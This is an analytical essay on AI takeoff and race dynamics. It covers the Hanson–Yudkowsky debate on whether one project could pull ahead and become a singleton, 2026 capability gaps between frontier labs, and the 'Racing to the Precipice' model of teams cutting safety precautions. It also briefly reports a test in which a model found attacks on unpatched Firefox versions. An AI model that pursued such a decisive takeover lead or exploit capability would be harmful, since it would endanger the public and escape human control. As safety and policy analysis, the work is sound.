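The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email.

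Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas were the reason, and thought that even seeing modern software would have made little difference. He thought a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that works in secret loses most of that help.

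Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that assist researchers, but much less so about machines that replace them. His tools made it easier to write and share documents, but they left the hardest part of the work to people. The engineers who designed the next version had the same brains as before, whereas an AI that designs better AI changes the designer too. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

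### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson next listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in an industry outperforms the others. Yudkowsky suggested more, and Hanson added many of them. The main factors are grouped below.

| Widen the gap in performance | Narrow the gap in performance |
|---|---|
| Lumpy design: a few crucial choices decide most of the quality | Leaks: competitors learn what the best one is doing and copy it |
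| Cumulative advantage: winning one round helps to win the next | Shared standards: similar designs make leaked information easier to use |
| Unequal resources | Dependence on suppliers: the winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains |
| Secrecy, and laws that stop competitors from sharing | Antitrust rules that limit how much a few can win |
| Prizes that cost far less to seize and defend than they are worth | Deals to share information or profits |

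Lumpiness matters because small advantages and disadvantages tend to cancel out. Suppose a design is scored on four yes-or-no choices worth 25 points each, and every team guesses. The average score is 50, but one team in 16 scores 100. If the score instead depends on 400 choices worth a quarter of a point each, the average is still 50, but only about one team in 50 scores above 55.

Adding competitors to a race tends to shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up but leave more teams far behind. If two teams draw their scores at random between 0 and 100, the winner finishes 33 points ahead of the loser on average. With nine teams, the winner finishes only 10 points ahead of the second-best team on average, but its lead over the average score grows from 17 points to 40.

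Hanson thought that history was moving towards smaller gaps between leaders and rivals. The ancestor of all life on Earth today seems to have wiped out all its competitors. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farming spread more evenly. Hanson estimated that about half of its spread came from farmers taking new land and half from their neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. In the Industrial Revolution, the pioneers in Britain needed a large outside economy for supplies and customers, and other countries soon copied their machines. Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. This is plausible, but the trend rests on a handful of events, and he later called the evidence from such transitions weak.

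### Two extreme takeoffs

In 2013 Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a pair of opposite scenarios, an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one.

| Condition | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So different that projects can hardly trade improvements | Similar enough to trade code and knowledge freely |
| Number of leading projects | Small | Very large |
| New research | Mostly secret | Mostly on sale or in print |
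| Source of an AI's improvements | Its own changes to itself, after a basic discovery that nobody else has | The rest of the economy and academic research |
| A very large AI | Acts as a single agent | Has to split into parts with their own goals |
| Projects that fall behind | The leader can shut them down | They catch up by importing cheap knowledge |
| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

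The conditions needn't all go together. A world could have similar designs and only three projects, or hundreds of projects that keep everything secret.

Yudkowsky used two comparisons to show how copying can keep a leader from pulling further ahead, even when knowledge brings more knowledge. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what richer countries had already learned. Hominids left chimpanzees further and further behind because useful mutations in one species practically never reached the other. Yudkowsky thought that hominids with the same improvements would not have pulled far ahead if genes could have passed between the species.

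China's growth suggests that a laggard can catch up, but China took decades to do so, and richer countries were mostly willing to sell it the machines. An AI project a few months behind would have far less time, and a leader that wanted to stay ahead would not help it.

A global takeoff wouldn't necessarily include people. Yudkowsky compared biological humans to a country whose laws keep foreign investment out, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. AI systems could trade improvements among themselves while humans stayed as they were.

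### When to sell a discovery

Most inventors do better by selling their inventions than by keeping them to themselves. Yudkowsky's example was the novelist Stephen King, who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers. The same holds for many industrial methods. Suppose a firm with 1 percent of an industry learns how to cut costs by a tenth. If it uses the method alone, it saves a thousandth of the industry's costs. If it licenses the method to every competitor for half of what they save, it earns about fifty times as much.

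A project would have no reason to sell something like Yudkowsky's imaginary trick that brings superintelligence in five seconds. Even a billion dollars would be too low a price, because the project would soon control everything the buyers have. The same may be true of a discovery that pays off within weeks. If the payoff takes years, the project has to buy chips and pay staff in the meantime, and it may have to sell something to afford them.

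Today's AI companies fall between Yudkowsky's two extremes. They sell access to their models to anyone but keep most of their training methods secret. Customers benefit from an improvement without learning how to make it, although a rival can still study the models' answers and train its own model on them.

Yudkowsky expected something closer to the local scenario, mainly because he expected very high returns on reinvestment. In 2008 and 2011 he had stressed how little AI projects borrowed from one another. But by 2013 he respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would replace the many incompatible designs, and he had noticed that chess programs improved faster once their programmers shared the code. This moved him "significantly" towards accepting that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the outcome might depend on policy, if a well-meaning project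 could get far enough ahead.

### The debate at Jane Street

On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Before the debate, 45 audience members supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, so the main effect was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson counted this as a win but gave it little weight, since people with contrarian views usually win such debates.

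Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, but they disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the basic design that lets a mind learn. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, and was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the many particular facts, skills and routines a mind has picked up. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of details. Few people would move to a new city in the desert just because it had a better street plan.

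Whether AI progress depends on a few big insights or thousands of small ones affects how far one team can pull ahead. If a few big insights matter most, one team could find one, use it to build an AI that finds the next, and move ahead of all the others. With thousands of small insights, the teams' advantages largely cancel out. Hanson imagined a team that knows thirty things its competitors don't, while they know thirty things it doesn't.

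Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have nearly the same areas as chimpanzee brains and are about four times as large, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, and apes raised among people don't become scientists. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. Language let humans pass on what they had learned, which brought little benefit until they did enough of it, and then they pulled away. He added that few animals will take orders, so a chimpanzee's failure in a human workplace may reflect its temperament more than its intelligence.

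Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about two AI programs by Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could modify its own rules, but its progress soon slowed. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and then built Cyc, an enormous hand-made collection of everyday knowledge. Hanson accepted Lenat's explanation, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc hadn't begun to improve rapidly either, even after people had spent many years adding knowledge to it.

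Hanson's best argument was that every AI team shares the advantages machines have over brains. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than brain cells fire, and software can change its own code. This explains why machines might overtake people, but not why one team's machine should overtake all the others. Yudkowsky replied that the first working AI would at first compete only with humans, because the other teams' programs would still be below the necessary threshold. He compared this to dialing a telephone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right doesn't connect you to 90 percent of the person.

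Hanson accepted the threshold in one case, brain emulation, because an emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all. But a sudden jump would require computing to be cheap already by the time emulation worked, and he thought that relatively unlikely. He also granted that a faster transition is more likely to be local, all else being equal.

Yudkowsky reported Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10 percent faster than its competitors' would soon control the whole market. Hanson objected that companies compete in many ways at once, so a small advantage in one of them seldom decides which company wins. Yudkowsky conceded that this was true in practice because markets are inefficient. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took about ten years to go out of business.

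Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other about secrecy. Hanson said that companies in Silicon Valley accept leaks because they learn from other companies' leaks. Yudkowsky answered that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets, and joked that his institute planned to keep its insights private while hoping everyone else would publish. If a project could do that, other projects' leaks would help it get ahead.

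In 2013, Hanson again argued that AI's ability to redesign itself was unlikely to cause a takeover by one small project. He reasoned that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had jumped only three times. He did not claim that AI had to follow the pattern of farming or industry. In a summary of the debate from the same year, Kaj Sotala reported that Hanson put the chance of a single hand-written AI going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Both thought that such a risk deserved some people's full attention.

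### Who was right about architecture and content

Modern language models partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. Their basic design, the transformer, is simple enough to describe in a short paper, and it can learn about almost any subject from text. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Lenat's hand-made collection of facts. But a transformer is useless before training, and the models became capable by training on an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

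Hanson's view of who would benefit has held up better so far. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years companies worldwide were building on it. Most of them train on similar data with similar chips, which fits the shared standards and common suppliers on Hanson's list. The models also became useful long before they could do everything a person can, so no company crossed a threshold alone. Such a threshold may still lie ahead if research speeds up sharply once AI no longer needs people for the last few tasks.

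### How close the developers are now

In 2026 several companies were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

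The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be used to convert these points roughly into time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been about 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At that rate, two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind the leaders in October, and Fable 5.2's record put Anthropic about two and a half months ahead of the previous best score.

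Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each open-weight model trailed closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The delay at release had been 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, so there is no sign that the lead is steadily growing.

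These delays change with the date and the test:

- Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. The figure grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model.
- Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the time. Counting from that day, the delay was 52 days. On another index, Kimi already scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.
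- In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests.

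The gap between open-weight models and the leaders was also larger on practical work than in overall scores. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as analysing data and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. A model that is three months behind on an index may therefore be further behind at the research that matters in a race.

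### The models nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that companies have released, at least to some customers. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Some of the gaps between limited and public release are known. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later. Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but did not release a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public until June. Raschka measures Ergo's delay from the release of Fable 5, which gives six months. If Mythos Preview was at least as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind Anthropic's best model.

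The followers have unreleased models too, so the true gaps could be smaller or larger than the gaps between released models. No public source compares the companies' best internal models on the same tests. A single comparison wouldn't be enough anyway, because a company might not yet have used an important new discovery in a finished model.

### Copying during an explosion

Today's leads of weeks or months are good evidence that no team will already be years ahead when an intelligence explosion starts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after that. Rivals now catch up partly because the leaders sell their models, publish some of their research and lose staff to one another. A project that expected to win outright could stop selling its newest model and keep it for its own research, as UberTool planned to. It would lose income but give rivals less to study.

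Even if leaks continued at the same rate, they might no longer be fast enough for followers to keep up. Suppose a follower always learns everything the leader knows three months late. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. To keep the ratio at 1.4 with monthly doubling, the follower would have to cut the delay to about two weeks. Hanson made the same point about timescales at Jane Street, where he said that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

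AI might also make copying faster. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox to find ways to attack versions that hadn't yet received them. It succeeded with six versions, for about $1,000 each. A similar system could perhaps reconstruct a rival's training method from a few published hints. Someone who stole the file containing the finished model wouldn't need to reconstruct the method.

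The thief would still need chips to run the model. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to the same issue of Epoch's newsletter. If developers in both countries used all of those chips to run the same AI researcher, the Americans would have about seven copies for every Chinese one.

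## The 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed

A team that expects its rivals to catch up within months has a reason to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how many precautions teams in an AI race would skip. Each team weighs a better chance of finishing first against a higher chance of disaster, and the paper works out how careful the winner will be. The eight-page paper contains the group's only published formal model of an AI race. MIRI announced it as a paper that Shulman had contributed to while he was a research fellow there.

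### The unpublished model of 2011

In their extended abstract of 2011, Shulman and Armstrong had already promised a simple game-theoretic model of a risky AI arms race for the full paper, but that model remained unpublished. According to the abstract, the risk of an accidental catastrophe would depend on four things:

- the number of competitors
- the amount of random variation in how long development takes
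- the exchange rate between risk and speed, meaning how much time a team saves by accepting a given amount of extra danger
- how strongly each competitor wants to be the first to develop a safe AI

The 2013 model includes a version of everything on this list except random variation in development times. Chance still determines how capable each team is, but once the teams have chosen their precautions, the one with the best score always wins.

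Leaving out chance probably makes the race in the model more dangerous. Skipping a month of tests hardly changes who wins if two equally good teams might finish years apart for reasons neither can control, but it decides the race if they would otherwise finish within days of each other.

### The rules of the race

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe and profitable with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

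A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that when *e* is 0.4, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

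Suppose total safety takes ten months, and capability is measured on the same scale. If *µ* is 1, the most capable team possible is ten months faster than the least capable. A team that chooses *s* = 0.6 spends six months on precautions and, if it wins, has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions has a better chance of winning. If its closest rival is equally careful, winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which equals *es*. But the team also adds risk when it would have won anyway. These two effects balance in a Nash equilibrium, at a level of precaution that depends on what the teams know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues solved three cases.

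### Nobody knows any team's capability

In the first case, the teams don't even know their own capability. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. The gain is therefore *es* × *ε*/*µ*, and the cost is *ε*/*n*. Setting them equal gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

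or total safety if this comes to more than 1.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.49, it wins about one more race in a hundred, and each of those wins is worth about 0.5, for a gain of 0.005. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, for a loss of 0.005.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. Suppose both teams start with total safety and then take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level. The first team to move lowers its safety to 0.82. The other replies with 0.70, and the next replies are 0.62 and 0.57, approaching 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 at the start and 0.25 at the end.

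Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams don't know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies in 2026 know more, since they can run their models on the same tests, but no test measures how much work remains.

### Each team knows only its own capability

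In the second case, a team can adjust its safety to its capability *x*. In the solution, every team sets its safety *s* to the same fraction *f* of its capability, so that *s* = *fx*, up to the maximum of 1. Stronger teams then take more precautions but still have higher scores. A team with capability *x* wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)^(*n* − 1).

Because stronger teams take more precautions, the scores are closer together than the capabilities. If *f* is one half, a rival whose capability is 0.02 higher has a score only 0.01 higher. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 can therefore beat rivals up to 0.02 more capable than itself. In general, lowering *s* by *ε* lets a team beat rivals up to *ε*/(1 − *f*) above it. The chance that its strongest rival is in that narrow band is

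(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2)/*µ*^(*n* − 1) × *ε*/(1 − *f*)

Each extra win is again worth *es*. The cost is *ε* times the team's original chance of winning. After putting in *s* = *fx* and cancelling what appears on both sides, the balance becomes *ef*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *f*, so *f* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). The equilibrium is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1.

Two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) thus spend half their capability on safety, and five such teams spend a fifth. If enmity is 0.5, two teams spend two thirds and five teams spend one third.

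*µ* no longer appears in the formula, so a team with a capability of 0.6 takes the same precautions whether its best possible rival has a capability of 1 or 10. But if the range is wider, the winner is likely to be more capable and therefore more careful.

### Everyone knows everyone's capability

In the third case, only the difference between the two strongest teams matters. If the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ* in capability, its safety is

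*s* = *Δ*/*e*

or 1 if *Δ* is greater than *e*. The 2013 paper says only that the second team has no reason to compete by lowering its own safety, because the gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper written with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, gives the second team's choice as well, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's safety.

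Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is three months ahead, so *Δ* is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which means spending six months on precautions. To finish first, the second team would have to spend less than three months on them, so its AI would have less than a 30 percent chance of being safe, and winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60 percent chance of a safe result, which it values at 0.5, so losing is worth exactly 0.3 to it and it gains nothing by taking more risk.

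The leader can't take more precautions either without risking the win. If it raised its safety to 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a higher expected payoff than the 0.35 from losing. In equilibrium the second team chooses 0.3. The two scores are then equal, and in the solution the stronger team wins.

With full enmity, the second team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it drops all precautions. A leader three months ahead can then spend only those three months on safety, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. It needs a ten-month lead to take every precaution. The best AI developers in late 2026 were weeks or a few months apart, but nobody knows how long total safety would take them, if it is possible at all.

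The next table shows the safety of the winner's AI for three pairs of teams, with *µ* = 1 and full enmity.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, but when they know every team's capability, a close race is dangerous even if the teams are very strong.

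### The overall risk

To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster for small *µ* | Chance of disaster for larger *µ* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), if *µ* is below *en* | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) |
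| Everyone's | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *µ* is below *e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) |

For small *µ*, the formulas are 1 minus the winner's average safety. The strongest of *n* teams has an average capability of *nµ*/(*n* + 1), and a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at that capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1. The leader's average advantage over the second team is *µ*/(*n* + 1), and a leader who knows everyone's capability sets its safety at its advantage divided by *e*. The formulas change for larger *µ* because some winners reach total safety and can't go beyond it.

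The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

These numbers show how much the risk in the model changes when one condition changes. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* in a real race.

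### Cheaper precautions

If *µ* is close to 0, differences in capability hardly matter, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. The risk falls as *µ* rises. For two teams with full enmity, increasing *µ* from 1 to 2 removes the risk when nobody knows any team's capability, and reduces it from 67 to 33 percent when each team knows its own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change *µ*, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

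Safety research can also raise *µ*, which Bova and colleagues describe as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it safe. Suppose the best possible team is still ten months faster than the worst, but better methods cut the time needed for total safety from ten months to five. The range of capability doubles relative to the time needed for total safety, so *µ* rises from 1 to 2. Quicker precautions would therefore reduce the risk even if the teams remained just as hostile and just as close in skill.

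*µ* also reflects how much the teams differ in skill. Even if skill matters a lot, *µ* is low and the race is dangerous when all the teams are almost equally skilled. Bova and colleagues likewise argue that companies cut safety spending when they are closer in capability. So an approach to AI that rewards skill is not enough to make a race safe if every serious competitor can hire equally good people.

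### Reducing enmity

Less enmity also reduces risk, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less to gain from beating it. Armstrong and colleagues summed up their advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

How much reducing enmity lowers the risk depends on what the teams know. For two teams with *µ* = 1 that know each other's capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67 to 10 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change cuts the risk only to 39 percent, and the risk stays close to a third even when enmity is almost zero.

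This happens because teams with very little enmity spend nearly all their capability on safety, which makes their scores nearly equal. If a weak team took slightly more care, it would lose to almost any weaker rival, whose AI would be more dangerous than its own. If the teams were completely indifferent to who won, every team choosing total safety would also be an equilibrium, but each would need some way of knowing that the others had chosen it.

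Sharing discoveries could also make the leader less careful. If everyone's capability is known, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If sharing some of its work halves enmity to 0.25 but reduces its lead to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.4. Sharing makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

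Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model, an idea Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Under the clause, companies promise to give good causes a share of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives away much of the prize, each company has less to fear from losing, so the clause has the same effect on its choices as lower enmity, even if the teams still dislike one another.

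The main example has two companies that know each other's capability, with enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 2. Without the clause, the risk of disaster is 23 percent, and each company's expected payoff before the race is 0.58. If both promise to donate everything, neither gains by winning, and the winner takes every precaution. If they consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, each company's expected payoff rises to 0.6, because the added safety is worth slightly more to them than the lost profit.

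That result depends on the winner keeping its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company with such large profits might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause is also less useful if teams are racing mainly for military power, because that is harder to donate than profits.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that teams with better relations could agree to leave the Nash equilibrium, especially when *µ* is low. Suppose the two teams that know nothing, with *µ* = 1 and full enmity, agree on total safety. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly lowers its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises to about two thirds and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The gain is small, so even a modest penalty might prevent cheating, provided the other team could detect it. But a team that suspects cheating may lower its own safety too.

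### When more teams make a race safer

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent if nobody knows any team's capability. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, however many teams there are. But the extra risk makes the team worse off only when it would have won anyway, which happens in half the races with two teams and in a fifth of those with five.

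If everyone's capability is known, extra teams reduce the leader's margin over the second-best team. For *µ* = 2 and full enmity, the leader takes every precaution only if that margin is at least 1. The chance of a margin that large is 25 percent with two teams but only 3 percent with five.

There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams make every competitor spend a smaller fraction of its capability on safety, but they also make the winner more capable on average. For *e* = 0.5, the two effects lead to opposite results at different values of *µ*:

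| Importance of capability (*µ*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.040 |

The curves cross at about *µ* = 3.8, but not until about 7.3 with full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues explain the exception by saying that only teams with low capability take risks, and that such teams are less likely to win when there are more competitors.

At *µ* = 4, this explanation isn't quite right. With two teams, a team takes every precaution if its capability is at least 1.5, but with five it needs at least 3. As a result, the chance that the winner takes any risk is higher with five teams (24 percent) than with two (14 percent). But a winner that takes risks usually takes smaller ones when there are five teams. The chance of disaster in that case is one sixth, compared with one third for two teams. For much larger *µ*, the original explanation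 holds. At *µ* = 10, the chance that the winner takes any risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.2 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting up teams would be a useful policy only in very specific situations, and somebody would have to make sure the new teams didn't remember one another's capabilities. They preferred to encourage teams to merge.

If capabilities are public, the effect of a merger depends heavily on which teams merge. Combining the two weakest of five teams leaves the gap between first and second unchanged, so the leader takes no more care. If the two strongest merge instead, the third team becomes the closest rival. Suppose the merged team is as capable as the stronger of the two, *µ* is 1 and enmity is full. The leader's average advantage then doubles from one sixth to one third, and the risk of disaster falls from 83 to 67 percent, the same as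 in a race between two teams. Mergers between leading projects could therefore reduce the risk much more than the change in the number of competitors would suggest, though the leaders may also be the least willing to merge.

### Why ignorance can help

In the paper's model, knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, unless it is zero anyway. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on *e* and *µ*.

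When *µ* is large, the risk is higher if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. With private capabilities, a high risk requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/*µ*^*n*. With public capabilities, a high risk requires only that the second team be close to the leader, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/*µ*. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 10, the risk is about 0.8 percent when capabilities are private and 5 percent when they are public.

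Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised teams to share information about their progress when *µ* and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They doubted that anyone could control this information well, and noted that secrecy might make it harder to build trust. The advice also assumes that luck doesn't affect who wins. Trager and his co-authors found that the ranking of private and public information can change when it does.

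### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as simple and named several possible refinements. When *AI & Society* published *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added to the abstract that the results would point to ways of making AI development safer if they were to "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

The model could include uncertainty about how safe a project is. Currently, a team that chooses *s* = 0.9 knows that its AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless powers to take the lead, which can't happen in a model where everyone judges the risk correctly. A team that wrongly believed its shortcuts were harmless would take them even if it had no enmity towards anyone, and it might beat an equally skilled team that saw the danger. Better evidence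 about risk could then make a race safer, even if information about rivals' progress makes it more dangerous.

The model also lets each team choose its precautions only once. In a real race, a team could begin carelessly and slow down after a frightening test result, or drop its precautions when it heard that a rival was close. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned possible extensions, including a step-by-step race, vague knowledge of capabilities, and levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams. For example, two allied laboratories might hardly mind losing to each other but race hard against a third.

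Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model. A careless team that finishes second does harm only by pushing the winner to hurry. This assumption makes sense if the first successful AI ends the race, but it makes less sense if several powerful systems appear within months of one another, because any of them might cause an accident. The payoffs are also simple, and later critics questioned them.

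The model only covers enmity up to 1. Above that level, a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of the paper. The same reasoning suggests that if everyone's capability is known, greater enmity would make no further difference, because the second team has already dropped all its precautions at 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, the risk would keep rising. With *µ* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 at an enmity of 1, but only 0.25 at an enmity of 2.

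## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

In the 2013 model, a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues found this counterintuitive and described it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information. If they are right, some attempts to make AI development safer by making it more open could backfire.

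### Who takes risks

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from the extra danger, whereas a strong team expects to win and has more to lose. When all capabilities are public, a strong leader may also take large risks, because a close rival could overtake it by skipping slightly more precautions.

The reason ignorance is safer than either private or public knowledge of capabilities is less obvious. With full enmity and *µ* = 1, two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every other team chooses less. Strong teams don't become more careful, because the rivals just below them now take more risks. With public capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can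 choose more than 0.5. But the average lead in capability is only a third, so the winner's safety also averages a third.

Public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. For two teams, the 2013 formulas make it the more dangerous of the two only when *µ* is above these values:

| Enmity (*e*) | Public knowledge is more dangerous if *µ* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 |
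| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

At full enmity with *µ* at or below 1, private and public knowledge of capabilities are equally dangerous, however many teams there are. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about one another is therefore too sweeping. When enmity is lower, making private capabilities public can reduce the risk.

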